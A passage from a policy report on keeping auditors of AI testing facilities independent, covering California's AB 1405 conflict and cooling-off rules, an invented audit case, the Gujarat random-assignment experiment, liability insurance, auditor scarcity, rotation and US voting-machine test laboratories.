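AB 1405 has the most detailed rules. Under the enacted text on CalMatters, a registered auditor must turn down a covered audit if any financial, business, employment or other "interest or relationship" could reasonably be expected to compromise its independence or objectivity. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count "by itself", so one could argue that an unusually large fee, or a reasonable fee plus a lot of other work, does. The Government Operations Agency can adopt further standards, which could include a limit on income from one client. Because licensed accountants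 may follow their profession's independence rules instead, two firms doing the same audit could face different independence rules.

### How California shortened its cooling-off rule

A cooling-off period is a set time during which an auditor may not join a former client or audit a former employer. According to an Assembly analysis of April 2025, the first version of California's AB 1405 barred an auditor from accepting a job with a client within 12 months of completing the audit. Amendments that month also barred an auditor from auditing a company that had employed it in the previous 12 months. Both rules appear in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, a copy of the bill collected in March 2026.

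The Senate rewrote these clauses on 25 August 2026, about two weeks before the governor signed the bill.

| Question | Earlier text | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| Who may not move? | The "AI auditor", which could be a person, partnership or corporation | The individual who conducts the audit |
| When may an auditor join the client? | 12 months after completing the audit | As soon as the individual stops taking part in the audit |
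| Is job-hunting allowed during the audit? | The text bars only accepting a job | No; the individual may not "seek, solicit, negotiate for, or accept employment" |
| When may a former employee audit the client? | After 12 months | After 12 months if the job involved material responsibility for, or participation in, the subject of the audit; otherwise at once |
| What financial interest is allowed? | Payment for the audit | Any interest that would not reasonably be expected to impair independence |

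The enacted text bans auditors from seeking work with the client during the audit, as the official digest describes, and keeps a narrower version of the 12-month rule for former employees. It drops the 12-month wait before an auditor may join the client, so an auditor could apply for a job there within days of signing a certificate.

The legislature's floor analyses list the August amendments without explaining them. One plausible reason for the changes is that California strongly protects workers who change jobs. The earlier text applied "notwithstanding" a chapter of state law that voids most noncompete agreements, so its drafters evidently saw a clash with that chapter. Another possible reason is that qualified people are scarce, and a year's wait might deter some of them from auditing.

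The new text is better in some respects. The old bars applied to "the auditor", and when the auditor was a company, it was unclear whether they covered its employees. The new rule also doesn't exclude someone who worked in a developer's marketing department. But dropping the 12-month wait after the audit is a weakness. A ban on negotiating during an audit is hard to enforce because the evidence is a private conversation, and it doesn't cover an auditor who only hopes for an offer. The wait was easier to enforce because proving a breach required only the dates of the audit and the new job.

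The Defense Department's CMMC programme is stricter, barring former advisers for three years. No fixed period suits every threat. The threat of self-review fades as the operator replaces the systems that the auditor worked on, which may take only a year or two at an AI testing facility. Friendships can last much longer, and shares create a conflict for as long as the auditor holds them. A facility law could reasonably set a 24-month bar for people who worked on the systems under audit, restore the 12-month wait before joining the client, and deal with shares separately.

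### Declare, verify and decide

Before each audit, the firm and everyone on the team would declare their ties to the operator, to any developer whose models it tests, and to those companies' affiliates. For a contractor like Harbour, the developers matter as much as the operator because they can take their business elsewhere. The declaration would cover the past five years and include:

- each company's share of the firm's income, with audit fees listed separately from other work
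- shares, options and loans held by the firm, its owners, the team or their close family
- free model access, computing credits, travel and other gifts
- donors and investors who also have money in one of the companies
- previous jobs, what the person worked on, and any exit agreement still in force
- job applications, offers and conversations about work
- any part of the facility that the firm or a team member designed, built, ran or advised on
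- public statements made on a company's behalf

The authority then checks the declarations. The easiest way is to ask the operator and developers to fill in the same form without seeing the auditor's answers, and then compare the answers. A mismatch may be an innocent mistake, but somebody has to explain it. Officials can also look at the firm's accounts, register of owners and contracts. California's register of auditors will not help much, because auditors do not have to supply information about their owners, clients or funding when they register. But registered auditors are not allowed to retaliate against staff who report misconduct to the state, so an employee could reveal a conflict that the firm had left out of its declaration.

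Finally, the authority accepts the tie, limits the auditor's role or disqualifies the auditor. The operator shouldn't make this decision, because it has an interest in a friendly auditor. The following rules are a proposal:

| Tie | Decision |
|---|---|
| Old or minor job at the developer, unrelated to testing | Accept and disclose |
| Public support for a law that the developer also supports | Accept and disclose |
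| Free access or credits for other research | Accept if small and available to other researchers; otherwise the auditor gives them up before the audit |
| A donor or investor shared with the developer | Accept if the funder has no say over audits and provides a small part of the budget; otherwise limit |
| One company provides more than 15% of income | Limit: an outside auditor repeats the critical checks |
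| Worked on the systems under audit in the past 24 months | Disqualify the individual; the firm may continue |
| Recent or current talks about a job | Disqualify the individual; another auditor reviews any work already done |
| Team member or close family owns shares | Disqualify the individual unless they sell first |
| The firm owns shares in the developer, or the developer owns part of the firm | Disqualify the firm |
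| The firm designed, built or ran part of the facility | Disqualify the firm from that part at least |
| Fee depends on the result | Disqualify the firm |

Declarations go out of date, so the team should update them when it submits its draft findings. By then developers have watched the auditors work for two weeks, which is when they are most likely to offer one of them a job. The public report should list every tie that the authority accepted or limited, along with the safeguard for each. The authority would publish this list, so the disclosure would come from someone other than the auditor, which worked better in the experiments.

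### A worked example

In this invented example, Larch Assurance, a firm with 20 staff, has applied to audit the testing facility of Kelso AI, a developer large enough for all of these laws to cover it. Larch earns $4 million a year, $1.4 million (35%) of it from Kelso. Larch's proposed lead auditor left Kelso 14 months ago, after running the team that maintained the test network. Nobody at Larch owns shares in Kelso. The table applies each law to these facts, assuming the law covers this kind of audit.

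| Law | 35% of income from Kelso | Lead auditor left 14 months ago | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1405, earlier text | Audit fees are allowed; whether income from other work is a "financial interest" is unclear | Allowed, as 12 months have passed | Larch may probably audit |
| AB 1405 as enacted | Depends on whether it would reasonably be expected to impair independence | The 12-month bar has ended, but the general test may still apply | Open to dispute |
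| SB 813 | Market-rate fees are allowed; the agency considers how Larch manages the relationship | No fixed period | May affect Larch's designation, but does not stop this audit |
| Illinois SB 315 | Fees alone are probably not a barred interest | The report must disclose any conflict | Larch may probably audit |
| FRONTIER bill, annual audit | The same | The same | Larch may probably audit |
| FRONTIER bill, IVO | Depends on the regulations and on where the other 65% comes from | Larch must examine its staff's independence | Impossible to say before the regulations exist |
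| White House accord | No rule | No rule | Larch may audit |

None of these laws clearly stops Larch from sending a woman who used to run Kelso's test network to certify it. If the audit had started three months earlier, the enacted version of AB 1405 would have barred her, but Larch could have avoided that by delaying the start a little.

Larch's finances would face stricter limits under the accountants' code. If a listed company or a client of similar public interest provides more than 15% of a firm's fees for two years in a row, an accountant from outside the firm has to review the audit before publication. If this continues for five years, the firm normally has to resign. For other clients, the threshold is 30% over five years. Larch is above both percentages, although the code was written for financial audits and doesn't bind it here.

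Larch would find it hard to reduce Kelso's share of its income. Its other clients pay it $2.6 million. To bring Kelso down to 15% without finding new clients, Larch would have to cut its work for Kelso to about $460,000 (0.46 / (2.6 + 0.46) = 15%). It would lose $940,000, nearly a quarter of its income. To keep all its Kelso work, it would need to triple its income from other clients. A strict cap would therefore favour large accounting and security firms, which have many other clients but may know less about AI testing. This is why the proposed rule is a second check rather than a ban.

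Under the proposed procedure, the authority disqualifies the lead auditor from this audit because she worked on the test network within the past 24 months. She may still lead audits elsewhere and, as a former employee, answer questions about how Kelso's network used to work. Larch names a replacement who has never worked for Kelso. Because of the 35%, a second firm repeats the connection tests and the stop drill.

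The authority then asks what the $1.4 million was for. Kelso's form lists $500,000 for last year's audit and $900,000 for "evaluation support". Larch had declared the same amounts but called the second "research services". The contract shows that Larch's engineers wrote and operated 60 of the 150 configurations on Kelso's test range.

This conflict is more serious than either of the two Larch presented as its main ones. AB 1405 as enacted would bar Larch from auditing those 60 configurations, because Larch built and ran them for Kelso. The other laws have no equally explicit rule against reviewing one's own work. The authority could let Larch audit the remaining 90 and have another firm audit the 60, but the two sets share a gateway and a monitor, and Larch's engineers helped choose the settings for both. The authority therefore disqualifies Larch from the whole audit. It also asks Larch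 to explain the vague description, because a firm that hides a conflict on its declaration may also hide a fault in its report.

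## Deciding who chooses and pays the auditor

Even if Larch had never built anything for Kelso, it would have had a reason to be lenient with a client that provided a third of its income. Rules on conflicts of interest can limit that pressure, but it will remain as long as the operator chooses and pays the auditor. An authority could choose the auditor itself, take over the payment, or make someone else bear the cost of a bad audit.

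| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who pays | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator hires | Operator | Operator | Quick, and needs no new public office | Lenient auditors get more work |
| Authority assigns | Authority | Operator, at a fixed fee | The operator can't shop around | The operator can still pay late or offer other work |
| Common pool | Authority | All operators, through a levy | No audit fee passes from operator to auditor | Needs a law, and officials have to set the fees |
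| State audits | Authority, using its own staff | Taxpayers or operators | The auditor has no clients to lose | The state may not find enough experts |
| Insurer chooses | Insurer | Operator, through its premium | The insurer loses money if the auditor misses a fault | Insurers cover only part of a catastrophic loss |

Illinois, the FRONTIER bill and the White House accord all let the developer hire its own auditor, though the bill would limit very large developers to licensed firms for their ongoing assessments. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes "a lopsided power dynamic" that already exists between outside evaluators and the companies they assess. California Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan said evaluators' contracts with those companies can create a conflict of interest, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from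 killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

State auditors would have no commercial reason to please an operator, and government inspectors already visit biological laboratories. The main difficulty is recruitment. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) points out that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, where the pay is better than universities can match. A state that runs its own testing facilities, as Britain does, would need someone else to audit them.

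### What an honest report can cost an auditor

Suppose an auditor earns $400,000 a year from an operator and expects to keep the work for four more years. It finds an open internet connection. If it reports the fault, the chance that the operator replaces it rises by 40 percentage points. The expected cost of honesty is:

0.40 × 4 × $400,000 = $640,000

The authority back-checks some audits and catches one false report in five, so a dishonest auditor has a 20% chance of paying the penalty. Honesty is cheaper only if 20% of the penalty is more than $640,000, which means the penalty must exceed $3.2 million. A small audit firm probably couldn't pay that much.

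If the authority assigns auditors by lot and the operator has no say, an adverse report doesn't affect the auditor's future work. The auditor then expects to lose nothing by being honest, so even a small penalty is enough to deter dishonesty. In practice, the operator may keep some influence, for example by complaining until the authority removes the auditor or by buying other services from the auditor.

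| Arrangement | Income at stake | Added chance of losing it | Expected cost of honesty | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator chooses | $1.6 million | 40 points | $640,000 | $3.2 million |
| Random assignment, no operator influence | $1.6 million | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| Random assignment, but complaints sometimes work | $1.6 million | 5 points | $80,000 | $400,000 |
| Random assignment, but the auditor also sells the operator $150,000 of advice a year | $600,000 of advice | 40 points | $240,000 | $1.2 million |

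The sums treat all lost income as lost profit, which overstates the loss to a busy auditor that could soon find another client. They also leave out bribes. With a $3.2 million penalty and a 20% chance of detection, a bribe of more than $640,000 would still make lying profitable, however the auditor got the job, so back-checks are still necessary under random assignment. If back-checks caught half of all false reports, a $640,000 bribe would be worthwhile only if the penalty were below $1.28 million.

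### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a reform of this kind over two years in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting factories to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator.

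The scheme already required audit teams to requalify every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were therefore probably skipping measurements.

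The researchers studied all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were eligible for these audits. They put 233 plants, chosen at random, under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit. The researchers had raised this money for the study, so the experiment did not test a levy.
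- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. These colleges never audited plants of this kind themselves.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

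Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to some of the plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants kept soot and dust from boiler chimneys within the legal limit, but the back-checks found 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the back-check readings.

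Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system were false passes. The new system reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Firms that worked under both systems reported more violations at plants under the new one, so the improvement apparently came from changing how auditors behaved rather than from attracting more honest firms.

The effect on pollution was more modest. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) The improvement was mainly in water pollution and depended partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduced the estimate to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be due to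 chance.

Most of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit, so a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor. An AI authority that received accurate reports but never suspended a certificate should not expect operators to fix many of the problems reported.

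### What the experiment leaves open

Every plant in the reformed group received the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the parts separately, and they expected some parts not to work on their own. Without back-checks, for example, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants could choose their auditors, an auditor known for leniency would still get work.

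Some separate evidence supports accuracy pay. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution in the reformed group rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group. But the researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else may have changed that month. A government that copied only the random assignment could not cite the experiment as evidence that false reports would fall by 80%.

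It is also unclear how far the result applies to AI testing. Two teams can measure the same chimney with the same instrument and compare numbers. Two auditors can similarly compare their findings on internet connections and expired credentials, but they may honestly disagree about whether a facility's monitoring is adequate. If the authority paid auditors for agreeing with the back-check on such questions, they might start guessing what the back-checker would say. Accuracy pay should therefore cover only tests with a definite answer.

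Gujarat also had more auditors to choose from. In the first year, 42 audit firms worked at the plants in the study, and more firms wanted the new terms than the researchers could use. Assigning auditors by lot has little effect if only two firms are qualified and one has a conflict. The back-checkers in Gujarat came from institutions that didn't compete with the auditors, but an AI authority might have to use a rival firm to check an auditor's work.

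The old system in Gujarat was also unusually bad. Nobody has shown that AI evaluators routinely invent results, so a reform would have fewer false reports to eliminate. But the plants were small or medium-sized businesses, and a large AI developer can put far more pressure on an auditor. The researchers warn that the benefits could shrink after two years, for example if back-checkers began colluding with auditors. They also suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where it takes time to learn a client's business, as it would at a testing facility.

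### Evidence from factory audits

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016), a much larger study but not an experiment, found smaller differences. It covered 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries from 2004 to 2009. The auditors all worked for one large company and checked whether factories that supplied international brands followed rules on matters such as child labour, wages and fire safety. Workers' lives could depend on such audits. In 2012, auditors certified a factory in Pakistan a few weeks before a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped behind locked exits.

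The researchers compared different audits of the same factory and adjusted for factors such as the size of the audit team and the number of previous audits. Auditors reported an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

| Feature of the audit | Difference in reported violations |
|---|---|
| A team member had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 8% fewer |
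| The team's best-trained member had taken one more training course | 0.14 more |
| A team member had a postgraduate degree | No clear difference |
| The team was all women, instead of all men | 6% more |
| The team was mixed, instead of all men | 7% more |

Who paid the auditor made a difference of about 0.6 violations per audit, roughly as much as four extra training courses. An authority with a small budget might gain as much from training auditors as from changing who pays them. Auditors' experience also helped, though each extra year helped less than the one before.

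These findings are associations, and the study counts only the violations auditors reported, with no back-checks to show what they missed. A returning auditor might report fewer violations out of friendship, or because the factory had fixed the problems the auditor pointed out last time. Short and colleagues adjusted for the fall in violations over successive audits but could not identify exactly why the results differed.

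The 8% effect is also much smaller than the fall in false reports in Gujarat. One likely reason is that the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so even a factory that paid could rarely seek out a lenient auditor. If so, who chooses the auditor matters more than who pays, and an authority that can't yet set up a levy should start by choosing the auditors itself.

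### The case for licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, who helped make the public case for outside checks after the 2026 incidents, has proposed a more ambitious system called regulatory markets. Developers would have to pay for oversight from one of several competing private regulators, which the government would license and hold accountable. The system works much like Fathom's IVO model, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

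Unlike an auditor, a private regulator would also work out the technical standards. In the version that Hadfield developed with Jack Clark of Anthropic, the regulator could also penalize a developer without dropping it as a client, according to Scholl in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*.

The main argument is again that AI changes too fast for detailed laws, and that legislators understand it less well than the companies building it. Some people who doubt that governments can write good rules want no safety standards for now, and Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* takes that position on frontier laboratories. Hadfield's proposal would at least make someone outside the company responsible for the outcome.

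Connecticut is trying a weaker version. A law passed in spring 2026 lets its consumer-protection department approve up to five IVOs in a multi-year pilot. Certification would help a company in court but would not fully protect it from liability. Fathom wants certified developers to get a "rebuttable presumption", according to Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance*. Under this presumption, a court would assume that the developer had taken proper care unless the other side proved otherwise. A certificate with that legal value gives developers even more reason to look for the most lenient verifier.

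Scholl thinks that competition would ruin the scheme, and his best example is the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and could go to a more compliant competitor if an agency refused to give the top rating. The agencies had government approval, as IVOs would, but a strict agency would have lost business immediately, while the penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened the agencies' survival. Governments have also been reluctant to destroy large accounting firms, because so few would be left.

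Hadfield's supporters can reply that a government can identify lenient auditors before a catastrophe by rechecking their work, and can withdraw the licences of those who missed faults. This reply is stronger for audits of testing facilities than for audits of models, because a judgement that a model poses an acceptable risk might take ten years to prove wrong.

The government could also keep several licensed firms but stop developers from choosing among them. Firms would then have no reason to compete on leniency. They might also have little reason to improve, unless the public authority gave more work to firms that did well in back-checks. That would preserve some of the competition Hadfield wants, with the authority as the customer.

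### The case for liability insurance

AI Frontiers argues for mandatory insurance because developers would typically choose and pay their independent verification organizations (IVOs). Under its proposal, developers would have to hold liability insurance, which covers damages they owe to others. The insurer would have a financial reason to assess the risk carefully, because it would have to pay the claims if it sent a careless inspector and an accident followed.

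Insurers have sometimes improved safety in this way. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, describes how a fire insurance company that Benjamin Franklin and others founded in Philadelphia in 1752 encouraged people to build in brick. Trout works for AIUC, an AI insurance company, so he has a commercial interest in the idea. A blog post from the Institute for Law & AI explains that an insurer may do more than a homeowner to prevent fires, because a fire-resistant house also protects the neighbours, and a company that insures the whole street benefits from that. Similarly, an insurer covering 20 testing facilities could find a fault at one and make the other 19 check for it.

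But an insurer worries only about losses that its client could be made to pay for. Weil and Arnold (2025) argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance probably won't work without liability. According to Noema, AI developers are liable under current US law only if they failed to take a well-established precaution that would have prevented the harm. The victim has to prove this, which could be difficult when few precautions for AI testing are well established. Published criteria for facilities would help, since a victim could point to a criterion the operator had failed to meet.

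Many insurers don't want to cover AI in any case. Tech Policy Press, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their cover for mistakes by AI systems. Another insurer, Mosaic, called the technology too much of a "black box".

### Whether insurers can price a rare catastrophe

Insurers usually set premiums from past claims, but there are none for AI catastrophes. Suppose each facility has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an accident that causes $10 billion in damage. The expected loss is $10 million a year, and the premium should be somewhat higher. The insurer doesn't know the true chance, so it looks at 50 facilities over ten years and finds no such accidents. A clean record would still occur about 5% of the time if the annual chance were 0.6%, which would justify a premium of $60 million. So even after ten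 years, the insurer can't be sure whether it is charging a sixth of the right price.

Losses may also coincide, because one new model could exploit the same flaw at many facilities in the same week. An insurer with 20 clients could then face 20 claims.

Insurers cap what they pay to protect themselves, but this also weakens their interest in safety. If the policy pays at most $500 million, the insurer's expected loss from the same accident is only $500,000 a year. An audit that cost $400,000 and halved the risk would save the insurer $250,000, so the insurer would not order it, even though the expected saving to society would be $5 million. The law would therefore still need to require audits, even if every facility had insurance.

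Two papers suggest ways to raise more money. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes a federal incident database to help insurers set prices, and a government backstop for losses too large for the private market. It also recommends licensing IVOs, so it treats auditors and insurers as complementary. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds. A developer would pay investors regular interest, and the investors would lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster occurred, though someone would still have to estimate the chance of that disaster.

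Developers could also insure one another through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) notes that many of the largest US law firms do this, and argues that AI companies would watch each other more closely if they shared the cost of accidents. These companies know the technology better than an outside insurer. But the companies that owned the mutual would control who inspected them, and they might agree to be lenient with one another. A law would have to forbid a developer from meeting its duty through an insurer it alone owned.

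The case for insurance is stronger for ordinary incidents. An intrusion like those of 2026 has identifiable victims and costs that an insurer can estimate. An open connection that leads to a small claim this year could lead to a catastrophe later, so an insurer that acts on small claims may prevent some large ones. Operators should have to insure against this kind of damage, but the insurer should not replace the auditor that the authority appoints.

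### A common pool for testing facilities

The best arrangement for testing facilities is probably a common pool, with the authority assigning auditors by lot from those it has approved. A conflict check would come before the draw. Operators would have good reasons to refuse some auditors, such as one that also works for a competitor, but they should have to prove those reasons. Suppose three of ten available auditors are lenient and the operator knows which. A single draw gives the operator a lenient auditor 30% of the time. If the operator may refuse one auditor without giving a reason, the chance rises to 53%, and to 71% if it may refuse two.

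The levy need not be large. Suppose there are 40 facilities, an average audit costs $400,000, and the authority back-checks eight facilities a year at $200,000 each. The total would be $17.6 million, or $440,000 per facility, plus administration. An equal levy would be hard on small contractors and non-profit evaluators, so developers could pay most of it in proportion to their spending on AI. The FRONTIER bill's threshold for a very large developer works out at about $3.3 billion of AI spending a year, and the whole levy would be about 0.5% of that amount.

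Officials would have to set each auditor's fee in advance, based on the facility's size. If the fee were too low to pay for the tests, auditors would skip some, as they apparently did in Gujarat.

Even with a pool, the operator would keep some influence over the audit, because it controls the site and employs the people the auditor needs to interview. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, and two of them believe it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Even an auditor with a guaranteed fee would learn very little from frightened staff, so a law that creates a pool should also protect employees who answer an auditor's questions.

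## Protecting independence when few auditors are qualified

Assigning auditors at random works only when several are able and allowed to do the job. An authority could approve eight firms and still have none it may send to a particular operator. American election officials have had a similar problem since 2006 with the laboratories that test voting machines.

### How many auditors there are

Nobody appears to have counted the people who could audit an AI testing facility. The available figures cover AI assurance in general, including firms that check hiring software for bias or advise companies on their AI policies. In November 2024 the UK government estimated that 524 firms sold AI assurance in Britain and employed about 12,600 people, but only 84 specialised in it. Commercial forecasts for 2025 and 2026 tend to combine assurance with sales of compliance software, so they are little help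 in estimating how many people could find flaws in a test network.

A facility audit needs people who can test network security and people who know how AI agents behave during evaluations. Security testers are fairly easy to find, because banks and cloud providers have hired them for decades. Experts on agents are much rarer. The outside organisations known for such work include METR, Redwood Research, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and most appear to have tens of staff. Britain's AISI is larger but runs its own tests. NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, cites a comment from Anthropic that talent is concentrated inside private AI laboratories, which leaves less capacity for independent evaluation.

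In The Korea Times article *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?*, James and Chase Malackowski, who run an AI assurance company, argue that large accounting firms know how to audit a company against written controls but would struggle to combine that method with expertise in frontier models. Evaluation laboratories have the expertise, but they test models and don't certify compliance, and many do research with the companies they would examine. The Malackowskis add that the Illinois law forbids auditors to have such relationships. This overstates the law, which by their own account bars a shared financial interest, because joint research need not involve one.

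### The work for 24 facilities

Suppose a country has 24 testing facilities and each annual audit takes 120 auditor-days, including preparation and the report. The audits would take 24 × 120 = 2,880 auditor-days a year. After training, travel and reviewing colleagues' work, each auditor might have 160 days a year for audits, so the country would need 2,880 / 160 = 18 full-time auditors.

Other checks add to the total. Back-checks of five facilities at 60 days each would take 300 days, and two short mid-year visits to every facility, at six auditor-days a visit, would take 288. The country would then need about 22 auditors. If a third of the work requires someone who understands AI agents, seven or eight of the auditors would need to have that skill.

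Deadlines matter even more. If a new law makes all 24 audits due in the same three months, each auditor has only 40 audit days, and the annual audits alone require 72 people. The authority can avoid this by spreading the facilities' first deadlines over a year.

The market is also too small to support many specialist firms. If an audit costs $400,000, eight firms would share $9.6 million a year, or $1.2 million each. Each firm would have enough work for just over two auditors. Most would have to sell other services to stay in business, and their most likely customers would be the companies they audit. Approving more firms could therefore create more conflicts of interest.

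### From eight approved firms to one

Suppose the authority needs an auditor for one operator. Of the eight approved firms, three have advised the operator and two others have financial ties to it, which leaves three. One of these must stand down under a rotation rule because it has audited the operator for three years. If the authority then withdraws approval from one of the other two because of poor work, only one firm remains.

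The table compares this strict approach with the narrower conflict-of-interest rules already proposed. Under the narrower rules, only one of the three advisers is excluded, because it designed, built or ran part of the facility. Of the two firms with financial ties, the one that owns shares in the operator is also excluded. The other, which earns a fifth of its income from the operator, remains eligible if an outside auditor repeats the critical checks.

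| Step | Firms left under strict rules | Firms left under narrower rules |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 8 |
| Remove firms because of their advice | 5 | 7 |
| Remove firms because of financial ties | 3 | 6 |
| Apply rotation | 2 | 6 (the lead auditor changes, but the firm stays) |
| One firm loses its approval | 1 | 5 |

The authority can still have one firm do the audit and another do the back-check if two are eligible. If only one is eligible, nobody can do the back-check or replace the auditor if its work is poor. The firm would know this and could raise its price. If it were busy, the operator would get no audit.

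Other operators would have different conflicts. Suppose each of the 24 facilities has its own operator, and each of the eight approved firms has a 5 in 8 chance of a conflict with any given operator. If the conflicts are independent, the chance that all eight firms are ineligible for a given operator is 2.3% ((5/8)⁸), and the chance that at least one of the 24 operators has no eligible auditor is 43%. With only six approved firms, the latter rises to 77%. In practice, large developers do business with nearly everyone in the field, so they would have the fewest eligible auditors, even though their audits matter most.

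NTIA says demand for auditors who meet the most rigorous independence rules could exceed supply and raise costs, at least in the short term. It adds that looser rules might attract more auditors but make audits less effective. NTIA also warns that overly strict credential requirements could create a shortage.

The narrower rules in the table ease the dilemma by excluding only firms with the most serious ties to the operator. They don't remove it, because a firm that gave the operator general advice last year may still hope to sell more.

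### Whether auditors should rotate

Rotation removes the auditor who knows the facility best, so an authority with few auditors needs a good reason to require it. Most of the evidence on rotation comes from financial auditing. The EU generally makes listed companies change audit firms after ten years, though some extensions are allowed. The United States requires the lead audit partner to leave the audit after five years but lets the firm stay.

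Some evidence suggests that changing the partner helps. In *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (2014), Lennox, Wu and Zhang used confidential Chinese records and found that auditors required more corrections to companies' accounts before publication in a departing partner's last year and a new partner's first. One plausible reason is that partners take more care when they know a successor will soon see their work. The result also fits Short and colleagues' finding that teams with a returning auditor reported slightly fewer violations at factories.

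The evidence on changing audit firms is less encouraging. *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Carcello and Nagy, 2004) found that accounting fraud at US companies was more likely in an audit firm's first three years with a client, and no more likely after a long relationship. But US companies can change auditors when they like, and a company planning fraud may replace a strict one. Italy is a better test because it has long required listed companies to change audit firms. *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015) found that earnings figures there were less reliable in the first three years after a change than in later years.

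Changing firms also costs money. When the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) studied the idea in 2003, nearly all the largest audit firms expected the first year's audit to cost over 20% more than later ones. These firms wanted to keep their clients, so they may have exaggerated, but a new team clearly has a lot to learn. If the 24 facilities changed firms every three years, there would be eight first audits a year. If each took 20% longer, or 24 extra days, the extra work would total 192 days a year. That is more than a year's work for one of the country's 18 auditors.

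An authority should therefore replace the lead auditor every three years but let the firm stay. Back-checks by another firm would provide some of the fresh scrutiny that people want from rotating firms. The authority could reconsider this once every operator had at least five eligible firms.

### The laboratories that test voting machines

The US Election Assistance Commission (EAC) accredits private laboratories to test voting machines against federal guidelines. Under its *Voting System Test Laboratory Program Manual Version 3.1* (2026), the standards agency NIST first assesses a laboratory's technical competence through its accreditation programme, NVLAP. The EAC then examines the laboratory's finances, record-keeping and conflict-of-interest policies, and its commissioners vote on accreditation.

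Accreditation can take a year or more. According to Route Fifty's *First labs get federal OK to certify voting equipment* (2007), the voting-equipment testing labs SysTest and iBeta received full accreditation in February 2007, 18 and 12 months after applying, respectively.

Only two laboratories are now accredited to test voting systems, according to EAC's *Voting System Test Laboratories (VSTL)* (2025). In late November 2026, EAC's *Voting Systems Under Test* (2026) listed only eight systems, four at Pro V&V and four at SLI Compliance. Pro V&V had 12 employees and two contractors in 2021, according to the Wikipedia article *Pro V&V*. A third laboratory would need to win customers from these two, so a shortage of work may be keeping competitors out as much as a shortage of skills.

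#### Fees

The manufacturer chooses the laboratory and pays it directly. EAC's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the commission has no legal power to collect the fees. If Congress gave it that power, the commission would assign the laboratories and pay them itself.

Until then the commission relies on rules of conduct. A laboratory may charge only for necessary services, and its fee may not depend on the outcome. It can't test a system it helped develop until at least three years have passed, the manufacturer has changed the hardware and software, and another laboratory has tested the system for certification.

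A manufacturer also can't change laboratories during testing. In 2007 the commission halted certification of a system from Sequoia, which had chosen iBeta as its laboratory but also listed two others as subcontractors. According to Route Fifty's *EAC halts certification of e-voting system* (2007), the commission wanted to avoid even the appearance that a manufacturer could influence the tests. A manufacturer can still choose a lenient laboratory at the start, although the rule stops it from leaving a strict one midway.

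#### The Ciber episode

In July 2006, four months before a general election, an association of state election directors closed its voting-system approval programme. It had accredited laboratories privately for more than a decade, and election officials still needed someone to approve late changes to their machines. According to the US Election Assistance Commission's *Testimony before the U.S. House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform* (2007), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had already warned that it probably could not recommend any laboratories before the end of the year. The commission therefore accredited laboratories without NIST's recommendation, which it could do only if it published its reasons.

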